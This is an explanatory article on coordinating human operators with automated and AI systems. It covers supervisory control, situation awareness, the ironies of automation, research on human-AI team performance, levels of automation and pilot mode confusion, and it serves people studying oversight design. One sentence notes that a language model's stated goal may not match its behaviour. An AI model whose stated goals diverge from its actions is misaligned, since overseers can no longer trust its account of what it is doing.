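# Coordinating people with complex AI systems: shared awareness, handoffs and supervisory control

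## What human-AI coordination requires and why complexity strains it

Human-AI coordination means fitting together the actions of a person and an AI system as they work on the same task. Examples include a driver whose car steers itself on a motorway, a remote assistant who advises robotaxis, a crew at an air-defence console, a doctor reading a scan that software has already marked up, and an engineer whose coding agent has been running for hours. In each case the machine does much of the task, but a person is responsible for the result. That person has to know what the system is doing, predict what it will do next, and take over or redirect it in time.

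The subject is older than today's AI. It developed within human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and most of its vocabulary comes from that field. Many of the early cases came from process plants and cockpits.

### The basic terms

In supervisory control, a machine does the task and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. That person is the operator, whether they are a driver, pilot, remote assistant or software engineer. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the operator's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe the operator more briefly as someone who initiates, monitors and adjusts processes that otherwise run automatically.

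Roasting a chicken involves all six functions. The cook decides when dinner should be ready (planning), sets the temperature and timer (programming), looks through the oven door now and then (monitoring), works out that the skin is burning because the rack is too high (diagnosing), lowers the rack (intervening) and starts with it lower next time (learning). Meanwhile, the thermostat runs its own control loop, switching the heating element on and off without the cook's involvement.

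The term predates computers. Roethlisberger and Dickson used it in 1934 to describe how tasks were divided among workers in a production team, according to *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, part of a study of military AI by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It has never implied that the two sides are equals. The supervisor decides what the work is for and judges whether it is going well.

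Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems*, built these three levels into a model of how people make decisions as circumstances change. A driver sees a ball roll out between parked cars (perception), takes it to mean that children are playing nearby (comprehension), and expects a child to run after it (projection). Researchers still argue over how to define the concept, but the levels are useful because they separate failures that look identical from outside. Better headlights could help a driver who brakes late because they missed the ball, but not one who saw it and didn't realize that children might be nearby.

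A mental model is the operator's working idea of how the system behaves and where it fails. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) distinguishes this fairly stable general model, which the operator brings to the task, from situation awareness, a picture of the current situation that needs constant updating. An operator with a wrong mental model can read every dial correctly and still mispredict what the system will do. For example, a cook might turn the dial to 250 degrees so that the oven will reach 180 sooner, but the element in a simple oven is either on or off and heats no faster at a higher setting.

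Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that partners in a joint task share and keep up to date. Two co-authors can arrange a phone call by e-mail without mentioning the paper they are writing, because their earlier exchanges make the subject obvious. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) give this example in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* and treat common ground as a process of testing, updating and repairing what the parties believe they share. It draws on what each party knew beforehand, what has happened since they began, and the visible state of the work. Someone who joins halfway through has missed what happened earlier, so the others have to spend time briefing them.

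Shared situation awareness is a narrower idea. It means that operator and system agree on the facts both need for their parts of the task. For example, a driver doesn't need to know the speed of each wheel, but driver and car must agree on which of them is steering. The National Academies note that some writers call this "common ground", but they prefer the language of situation awareness because it comes with well-developed measures, which common ground lacks. The two terms are still worth distinguishing because common ground also includes the communication and checking that produced the agreement. Shared situation awareness covers only the agreement at a given moment, which an examiner can test by stopping a simulation.

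A handoff is the transfer of control, or of a decision, from a system to a person or back. In a relay race, the runners must pass the baton within a short stretch of track while both are close to full speed, so the receiver starts running before the baton arrives. The receiver also watches the incoming runner and may start more slowly if that runner looks tired. A coach shouting the exact moment would only add confusion. A receiver who stood still, facing the other way, until the baton touched his hand would lose the race. A person who takes over from an automated system without warning is in roughly the same position.

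### What joint work demands of any partner

Klein and colleagues extended Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay teams, football coaching and motorway traffic. They call an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms don't meet this definition, because neither is responding to the other. From this definition, Klein and colleagues derive four demands on anyone who takes part in a joint activity.

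The parties need an agreement to work together, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. It is usually tacit, and the parties have to keep renewing it. In Klein and colleagues' example of a two-car convoy, Bob does not know the way home from a party and follows Alice, who does. Alice has to slow down and pass up a complicated short cut, giving up a small goal of her own for the joint one. Each also owes the other a signal before leaving the convoy. If a friend arranged the convoy and Bob is unsure whether Alice agreed to it, he may conclude that she is lost when she turns down a string of side streets. He may then drive off, and she will circle back to look for him.

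They also need mutual predictability. Alice can plan only if she has a fair idea of what Bob will do, how long it will take him and how hard he will find it. Shared routines help partly because they make inaction informative. If everyone who sees smoke is supposed to call out, a partner's silence is evidence that he has seen none.

Mutual directability means that each party can deliberately change what the other is doing when conditions or priorities change. Parties who cannot influence each other are not coordinating, even if they share the same space. In a convoy, for example, Bob can flash his headlights to make Alice pull over, which makes the convoy more resilient.

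Finally, partners have to maintain common ground. They brief each other beforehand, add reminders, report what the other could not see, watch for signs that their understandings differ, and correct the differences. The most important things to share are roles, routines, skills, goals and what Klein and colleagues call stance, meaning how tired, pressed or distracted each party is. The recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive its content, understand it and act on it, and the sender needs some evidence of which steps the recipient has completed. A dashboard warning lamp provides no such evidence unless its designers give the driver a way to supply it.

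A machine does not agree to anything in the way Alice does, but its designers can build in behaviour that serves part of the same purpose, such as a signal before the system gives up control. Researchers applied the four demands to machines and identified ten challenges: taking part in the compact, modelling the partner's intentions and difficulties, being predictable, being directable, showing status and intentions, reading the partner's signals, negotiating goals, planning with the person, helping manage attention, and limiting the effort that coordination takes. Four of the ten challenges are especially hard for machines.

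The flexibility that makes a system capable also makes it harder to predict. A lift is predictable because it can do so little. A system that adapts to its surroundings or its operator's habits may behave differently next month, which would make the operator's experience with it out of date.

Managing attention is hard because a useful warning has to come before the failure. The system must measure how close it is to its own limit, but it often can't detect the conditions that cause it to fail. An autopilot can correct for ice on one wing so smoothly that the crew learns of the ice only when the autopilot can no longer compensate, and they then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. Designers usually add an alarm with a fixed threshold, but because the threshold ignores context, the alarm tends to sound too early and too often, or too late.

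People easily notice a partner's signals, such as a pause, a change of pace or silence, but most machines receive only commands. Sensors can detect where a driver is looking and whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, but neither shows that the driver understands the situation.

Traditional planning software is poorly suited to goal negotiation because it accepts a set of goals, returns a complete plan, and has no procedure for discovering partway through that a goal should change. Language models have removed part of this obstacle by letting operators discuss goals in ordinary words, but a model's stated goal may not match its behaviour.

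Researchers disagree about whether to call such a machine a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word misleads users, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances" because they make clear that the machine serves the person's goals. The National Academies committee conceded that the AI systems of its day fell well short of a good teammate but kept the metaphor, pointing out that armed forces have long worked with animals and that team members need not have equal authority. The choice of word matters less than the dispute suggests. The four demands arise because two parties' actions depend on each other, and a tool that acts on its own for minutes at a time creates that dependence whatever it is called. Shneiderman's concern about expectations is still valid, because an operator who thinks of the system as a colleague may wait for a warning it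 was not designed to give.

The same committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform the person or the machine alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its output, and exert control in time. Four decades earlier, a psychologist had explained why automation tends to weaken those abilities.

### Bainbridge's ironies

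Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, because nobody chose them to make a sensible job for a person. The machine does the easy parts, and the operator's remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.

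Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and undershoots the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. This loss of skill matters because a takeover usually means that something is already wrong and needs an unusual remedy. Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge recorded a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would have no way to acquire them.

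The person who takes over also lacks information. Someone who runs a process by hand has a mental picture of it, made up less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions already worked out. That picture takes time to form, so manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once must act without that picture. An operator who has lost track of a task the machine has been doing is now described as "out of the loop".

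Bainbridge thought that monitoring, in its usual form, was humanly impossible. Even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Automatic control can also hide a fault. For example, a controller can compensate for a slow leak and hold the readings steady until it can compensate no further, so operators see the trend only when it is out of control.

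Automation also makes the operator's authority unclear. The computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear standard for accepting or rejecting its decisions.

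Bainbridge's final irony is that the best automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators stay in practice by dealing with frequent alarms, and these systems give them few chances to do so.

Some of these steps are stronger than others. The loss of practice and the loss of the running picture follow from the division of labour, and are a risk wherever takeovers are rare. The claim about checking is too strong as a general rule, since judging a result is often far easier than producing it. A dispatcher who could never plan routes for forty vans can still see that one of them has stopped on a level crossing. Checking is difficult when a bad decision looks like a good one until its consequences appear. Bainbridge also limited the argument by saying that a system should shut itself down where this is simple and cheap,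 so that the operator does not have to take over in a hurry. That option is unavailable to an aircraft in flight and only partly available to a car in the fast lane.

*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisited her argument three decades later, using case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persist.

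### Four routes from complexity to difficulty

Bainbridge had in mind an operator with one plant, run by a computer whose decisions engineers could fully specify. Systems have since become more complex and have a higher degree of automation, meaning that the machine does more of the perceiving, deciding and acting, and does it more independently. This complexity makes coordination harder in four ways, which an invented delivery service can illustrate. The service starts with a single robot, which travels along a fixed stretch of pavement to one block of flats.

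Systems acquire more behaviours than a person can hold in mind. When functions interact, each combination can behave differently, and ten functions that can each be on or off have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. Nobody learns that many cases, so operators rely on a simplified mental model that is usually right. When it is wrong, one result is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. In its first month, the delivery robot either rolls or stops, and its operator can predict it completely. Later versions cross roads, ride in lifts, steer round crowds and slow down near dogs, so an operator who sees one standing at a kerb can think of half a dozen reasons for it.

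Failures also become rarer and less familiar. Engineers fix the failures they have seen, and they see the common ones first, so the remaining failures are increasingly ones that nobody has rehearsed. Bainbridge's point about lost practice applies here, and because the remaining failures have little in common, experience with the last one does little to prepare an operator for the next. The first robot used to catch on the same raised paving stone most weeks, and its operator could free it easily. A later model runs for weeks without trouble and then drives up the ramp of a removal van because its software has classified the ramp as the entrance to the flats.

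An operator may be unable to tell why a system acted as it did. Bainbridge held that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient, so that an operator who disagrees can trace the steps back. A learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules that an engineer wrote, has no such steps to trace. People then assume, as they do with one another, that their partner sees what they see and will react as they would. Klein and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in many settings, but it is much less reasonable for a machine that has different sensors and interprets their data differently. For that reason, the National Academies see ample room for mismatch between the person's picture of the situation and the machine's. The first robot stopped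 when there was something in front of it, but if a learned robot stops on an empty pavement, its operator cannot tell whether it has detected a hazard that the video does not show or has classified a shadow as a hole.

The fourth route is the number of systems per person. Much of the saving from automation comes from having each person supervise more systems, so a company whose robots need help less often will want to give each operator more of them. Fan-out is the maximum number of systems one person can supervise without their performance falling below what is required. If a running picture of one plant took a quarter of an hour to form, nobody can keep hundreds of such pictures current. The delivery service now has two thousand robots and four operators, and an operator looks at a given robot only after it has signalled for help. On a snowy morning she has perhaps twenty seconds to work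 out where it is, what it was doing and what it has already tried, because six more signals are waiting.

One of these routes partly offsets another. Suppose each robot makes twenty trips a day and needs help once in a thousand trips. A person in charge of a single robot would have to help it only once every fifty days, and would have half forgotten what to do. The four operators with two thousand robots receive forty calls a day, ten each, so they regain much of the practice that Bainbridge saw operators losing. They do not regain the running picture, since every call comes from a robot they were not watching. The practice also doesn't extend to the strange cases. A failure that occurs once in a million trips happens in this service every twenty-five days, and each operator handles one about every hundred days.

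## Dividing the work between the person and the machine

In about a hundred published experiments, people and machines working together did not, on average, do better than whichever of the two did better alone. A delivery company that puts four operators in charge of two thousand robots has assumed that the combination will do better, and that assumption needs checking before anyone divides the work.

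### Whether to combine them at all

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people, an AI, and the two together did the same task. They put the 370 results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

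A hospital that compares its doctors with and without the software sees only the gain. To find out whether the doctors make the software's results worse, it also has to test the software alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour experiments in which AI helps people, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the negative result.

Combining people with AI reduced performance when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). It improved performance when the task was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although with only 34 results the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves a lot of routine filling-in, which the AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision,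 and the person then had the final say.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%.

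Giving the person the last word can make the combination less accurate than the machine alone. Suppose the machine alone is right in a share *A* of cases and the person overrules it in a share *q*. Among the overruled cases, the person is right in a share *h* and the machine in a share *m*. The combination is then right in *A* + *q*(*h* − *m*) of all cases, so overruling helps only when *h* is greater than *m*. The second term was −4 percentage points for the hotel reviews and +17 for the birds. A person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they will be right more often than the machine when the two disagree.

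If a machine is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no task, a person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases. The machine will be right in 19 of those and the person in 4. A person who overrules the machine at every disagreement therefore lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%. To improve on the machine, the person has to pick out the 4 cases without also overruling it in many of the 19. Someone who could do that reliably would probably be right more than 80% of the time on their own.

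The experiments used AI systems from 2020 to 2023, so the averages may not hold for stronger models. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creative work. There is also some reason for concern about stronger models, because as AI improves it will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the kind of tasks where adding a person made results worse.

But nearly all the experiments tested one arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to how well this arrangement worked. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a sizeable loss to a large gain. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that neither party can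 do alone, which include many of the jobs that robot and vehicle operators do.

### Leaving the person out

If a machine does a job better without a person, the obvious answer is to let it work alone. Passenger lifts once had attendants, who lined the car up with the floor and worked the doors. Engineers automated both jobs, and nobody now proposes bringing back an attendant to supervise the levelling, since the attendant would have to be paid and would make some mistakes.

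Better average accuracy isn't enough to justify removing the person, however, because some errors are much worse than others. Imagine ten thousand cases in which the machine alone makes 200 small errors costing £10 each and 2 severe ones costing £10,000 each, a total of £22,000. With a person checking, there are 300 small errors but only 1 severe one, a total of £13,000. The combination is cheaper even though the machine alone makes fewer errors. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can do far more harm than a common one. Deciding whether to remove the person therefore requires counting the severe errors, which takes many more cases because they are rare.

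The machine must also be able to reach a safe state without help, as a lift does when it detects a fault and stops. Even where stopping is safe, the machine has to detect when to stop.

Designers should also plan for the tasks left over after automation, which Bainbridge warned about. A robotaxi company may have no driver in the car but still employ people to send it guidance when, for example, a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. The company should design this new job as carefully as the driver's old one. Finally, somebody must be able to change the machine's goals while it is working, unless those goals are as fixed as a lift's.

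These conditions often hold for part of a task. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure many times a second without the driver approving each pulse, but the driver still decides when to brake. It is then useful to ask which parts to hand over completely, which to share and which to keep.

### Stages and levels

The best-known scheme for dividing the work is a scale of automation that Sheridan and William Verplank described in 1978, writing about undersea robots. At the low levels, the machine offers the person a list of options. Higher up, it picks one and acts if the person approves. Higher still, it acts unless the person vetoes it in time, and at the top it acts entirely on its own.

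In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the work. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. When a drone is used to search a hillside for a missing hiker, these are filming the ground with a thermal camera, judging whether a warm patch is a person, deciding where to look next, and flying there. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The drone might fly entirely by itself, only suggest where to look next, and leave every judgement about warm patches to the rescuer.

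The two dimensions together give the degree of automation, according to slides from NASA. One system has a higher degree than another if it does more at one or more stages and no less at the others. This definition can rank some pairs of systems, but it doesn't measure how much they differ, and other pairs can't be ranked. For example, neither of two drones is more automated if one identifies people in the images but waits to be given a route, while the other chooses its own route but leaves the images to the rescuer.

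In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the older habit of listing what people and machines each do better and assigning jobs accordingly. That method assumes that a person's remaining jobs stay the same when a machine takes one over, but they rarely do. When cruise control takes over the accelerator, for example, the driver must now remember that it is on, know what speed it will return to and cancel it before a bend.

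Jeffrey Bradshaw, Woods and others later made a similar objection to levels of autonomy. The same machine can be self-sufficient at one task and incapable of another, so a single level describes it badly. A level also leaves out what the person and the machine have to exchange. When a machine acts unless vetoed, an operator who can see the reason for an action is in a very different position from one who sees only a countdown.

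Some of the best evidence for critics of level-of-automation scales comes from an attempt to use one. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) revisited an experiment in a nuclear control-room simulator, where two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices had done. They counted the devices' actions, timed them, and subtracted the work that operators had done by hand. The results varied so much with the method of calculation that almost any classification was possible. In a real plant, how much the automation does depends on what is happening, so its level isn't a fixed property of the equipment.

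The scales also have defenders. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) treats the level of automation as something an experimenter can vary. It examines the idea that intermediate levels preserve situation awareness by keeping the operator involved. It also examines adaptive automation, which changes the division of work during the task to keep the operator's workload manageable. For example, the drone might take over the images while the rescuer is busy on the radio, then hand them back afterwards. Testing either idea requires a way to say that one arrangement automates more than another.

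Kaber later became less satisfied with the existing models and called for finer-grained ones. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others would meet some of his concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to support designers with prototypes and realistic experiments rather than with "models of questionable predictive value". The two camps are partly addressing different jobs. A scale helps researchers compare two versions of the same system in an experiment, but it is much less useful to someone who has to build the system and needs to know what to put on the screen.

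### Working through a drone search

Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed coactive design, which starts from interdependence, the ways in which each party's work relies on the other's. The approach clearly resembles Bradshaw's earlier work with Klein and Woods on the demands of joint activity. For every subtask, the designer asks who can do it and how reliably, who can help, and whether the help is necessary or merely useful. The designer then works out what each party must be able to see, predict and redirect for that help to work.

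The following invented example applies this method, called interdependence analysis, to the search for the hiker.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What each must see | What each must predict | What each must redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to search | Rescuer | Drone, by reporting what it has covered | Rescuer: ground covered and battery left. Drone: boundary and priorities | Rescuer: how long an area will take | Rescuer: the boundary, during the flight |
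| Fly the route | Drone, except near cables | Rescuer, by marking hazards | Rescuer: position and planned path. Drone: marked hazards | Rescuer: when it will turn back | Rescuer: skip a leg, hold or return |
| Find a possible person | Drone in the open; neither reliably under trees | Each can check the other | Rescuer: warm patches and ground the camera couldn't see | Rescuer: where the drone is likely to miss someone | Rescuer: search again, lower or slower |
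| Confirm that it is the hiker | Rescuer | Drone, which must hold the camera on the spot | Rescuer: live video. Drone: the chosen spot | Rescuer: how long it can stay. Drone: whether an answer is coming | Rescuer: camera angle. Drone: ask for an answer before the battery runs low |

The third row shows why the method is useful. On a scale, the drone would have a high level at the analysis stage because it identifies people by itself. The designer might then give the rescuer a screen that stays blank until the drone finds somebody. But the drone is unreliable at finding people under trees, and the screen would be blank whether the wood was empty or the camera could not see into it. The rescuer needs both a map of the ground the drone flew over but could not search and a command for sending the drone back at a lower height.

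In the last row, the rescuer needs live video to confirm a find, so losing the radio link in a deep valley makes the subtask impossible. The designer could have the drone store the image and position, climb until the link returns, and then send both, or could station a second rescuer on the ridge. Either choice gives the team another way to confirm a find, which nobody would have looked for if the specification had only said "person confirms".

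The method also shows where help is optional. The rescuer does not have to mark cables if the drone stays high enough to clear them, but marking them lets it fly lower and search better. An arrangement that benefits from the rescuer's help but does not depend on it will still work when the rescuer is too busy to give it.

The table produced by interdependence analysis can run to hundreds of rows for a real system, and its entries are only as good as the designer's knowledge of what each party can do. The table also lists possible arrangements but does not predict how well people will perform in them. For example, it would not show the designer that letting the drone choose the route might make ordinary searches faster but leave the rescuer lost when the drone goes wrong.

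### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

Many human-factors researchers think this happens generally. They expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine work but worsen recovery when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. According to the NASA slides, the effect is strongest at the first failure.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the claim on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of the four had published it in 2014, with Linda Onnasch as lead author. Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment on each outcome, giving tied ranks where the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1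 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls, and averaged it across the experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The benefit to routine performance is clear, but the results for workload and situation awareness are on the edge of statistical significance. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

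The most influential finding concerned the boundary between the stage where the machine only helps people understand the situation and the stage where it also chooses what to do. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the routine benefit was larger (+0.68) and the harm after a failure was much larger (−0.90). The proposed explanation is that people who choose their own actions have to keep their picture of the situation up to date, and that they stop doing so when the machine chooses for them. This explanation is plausible, and it has given designers the simple rule of automating the analysis but leaving the choice to the person. The evidence for such a large harm is limited, however. Judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a failure.

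Most of the participants were students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the shortage of real operators in complex settings was a drawback. This might matter because a student who has practised an artificial task for an hour has little to fall back on when the automation stops, whereas a licensed plant operator has years of training and a crew.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with eight licensed crews of three in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. The crews worked through procedures with a computerized aid at four degrees of automation, starting from manual. In each scenario the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. The aid could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew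 were supposed to close a separate block valve, and to close it again when later disturbances reopened the relief system.

The results did not fit the lumberjack effect. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, while workload and the crews' handling of the failure did not change detectably. The Jamieson and Skraaning slides also describe an earlier simulator experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without detectably worsening performance after failures. A summary table in the slides lists the participants as licensed operators, but that experiment is weaker evidence than it appears because, according to another slide, most were engineers, they worked alone and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

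Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the nuclear study. The most important is that it tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve broke, but the aid itself did not give bad advice or suddenly stop working. The same distinction applies to satellite navigation. A driver who relies on the device for the route may have more attention to spare for finding a way round a closed road, but that reliance is dangerous if the device directs the driver the wrong way down a one-way street. If more automation helps with the first kind of failure and does harm with the second, the nuclear result and the lumberjack effect could both be right.

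They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. At the end of a scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Stopping the simulation to ask for the position would have tested more directly what the operator knew at that moment.

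The study also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not have detected a trade-off between routine work and recovery. It had only eight crews, and with so few, a difference between two conditions must be larger than about one standard deviation for a simple comparison to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The operators, however, reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

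Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. To address the objection about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They have also argued that operators might report difficulty because they found the automation unfamiliar or disliked it. That is possible, but dismissing the ratings altogether would be odd, since a crew that feels out of the loop may behave differently in a more serious event.

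Endsley has since sided with Wickens and colleagues on four of their five points. She disagrees on the fifth, about the stuck valve, which she considers representative of many real failures, so the defenders of the lumberjack effect don't agree on what would count as a proper test of it. She adds that a valve stuck in every scenario, so a crew that had seen one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that they randomized the order of the conditions, and that many crews still failed to find the block-valve solution or found it late. Randomizing spreads the effect of practice across the conditions, but it doesn't restore the surprise of a first failure, which is where the lumberjack effect should be strongest.

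In a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, Endsley also attributes 58% to loss of situation awareness or to crews being out of the loop. This is good evidence that experienced professionals have this problem, but it can't show that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because nobody has counted the flights on which similar automation failed and the crew coped.

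By contrast, Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that a high level of automation lowered situation awareness, although it improved performance and reduced mental workload. The opposite results for awareness in these two nuclear studies are a reason to distrust any rule that depends only on the degree of automation. The kind of procedure, the display and the way researchers measure awareness probably matter as much.

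The laboratory experiments give fairly good evidence that the trade-off can happen, particularly when the automation fails and the person has to resume the task by hand, but designers can't use them to predict how large it will be for trained staff. The nuclear study shows that the trade-off doesn't appear everywhere, or at least not strongly enough to detect with eight crews, and that realistic work with a functioning aid can differ from a laboratory task. It doesn't show that a crew would cope equally well if the aid gave wrong instructions.

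### Choosing a division while the dispute continues

A designer can still reason about the choice by asking how bad recovery would have to be before more automation wasn't worthwhile. Let *B* be the gain on each routine occasion, *p* the chance of a failure and *C* the extra loss when a failure happens. More automation is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC*, and the two sides disagree mainly about *C*.

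Suppose that letting the drone choose its own route saves six minutes per search, but its choice goes badly wrong once in a hundred searches. The other 99 searches save 594 minutes in total, so the automation breaks even if the mistake wastes nearly ten hours. The designer can accept the automation if the rescuer would notice the mistake within an hour, whichever side is right about the lumberjack effect. But if the rescuer might cross off a valley that the drone never searched, a hiker could freeze, and no amount of saved time would make up for that.

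Where a failure could do that much harm, it makes sense to keep the person choosing the action, though the evidence for this rule is incomplete. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives it some support from an experiment with pilots. In one arrangement, the computer located and identified a target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation. Their response time measures attention rather than recovery from a failure, but the result suggests that making a real decision keeps a person more engaged than watching does.

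The decision left to the person must require judgment and allow time for it. An operator who presses "approve" four hundred times a shift, with no time to look at the alternatives, isn't really choosing. In the drone search, the rescuer could pick the next area from a map of covered and uncovered ground while the drone works out the flight path. The rescuer would then use their knowledge of where lost hikers tend to go, and would have to look at the gaps in the search every few minutes.

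The designer should also compare the candidate arrangements in a trial with the people who will do the work, measuring both routine performance and recovery from failures. The trial should include failures in the world, such as a sudden fog bank, and failures in the automation, such as a detector that reports a wooded slope as clear. Skraaning and Jamieson's later classification of automation failures is a useful source of other examples. A rescuer who has already noticed the detector make a mistake will be watching for it the second time, so the trial needs enough people to compare their first encounters with a failure.

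## Checking that the operator can predict what the system will do

Before running a trial with real operators, a designer can check on paper whether the display and manual give them enough information to predict what the system will do. The case for this check comes largely from airliners, where the automation repeatedly did things that experienced pilots did not expect.

### What surprised airline pilots

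A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to an input. For example, the volume button on a phone changes the ringtone volume in one mode and the music volume in another. According to the chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine whose response depends on it. Blaming only the person or only the machine therefore leaves part of the error unexplained.

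Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 about its flight management system, a computer that can fly a whole programmed route. Of 887 pilots at one airline, 135 replied. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had had such problems may have been more likely to reply. But in Earl Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft were also still being surprised. Experience with similar cockpits seemed to help. Only 11% of the 19 pilots with such experience reported modes they did not understand, compared with 54% of the 104 pilots without it.

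The pilots also described incidents, and in 28 of these reports the system had changed mode without a command. For example, if a pilot set a fixed rate of climb and the airspeed then strayed too far, the system would switch to a different climb mode, and the rate of climb could change sharply.

In another incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft later reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level while its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The crew found the cause and started the descent themselves, and the computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to catch up with its planned path.

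Wiener summed up his survey in three questions that pilots of such aircraft keep asking: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The crew in the late descent could answer the first, since the aircraft was plainly flying level. They took some time to answer the second and seem not to have foreseen what the aircraft would do next. The NASA paper *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to similar difficulties in identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what comes next.

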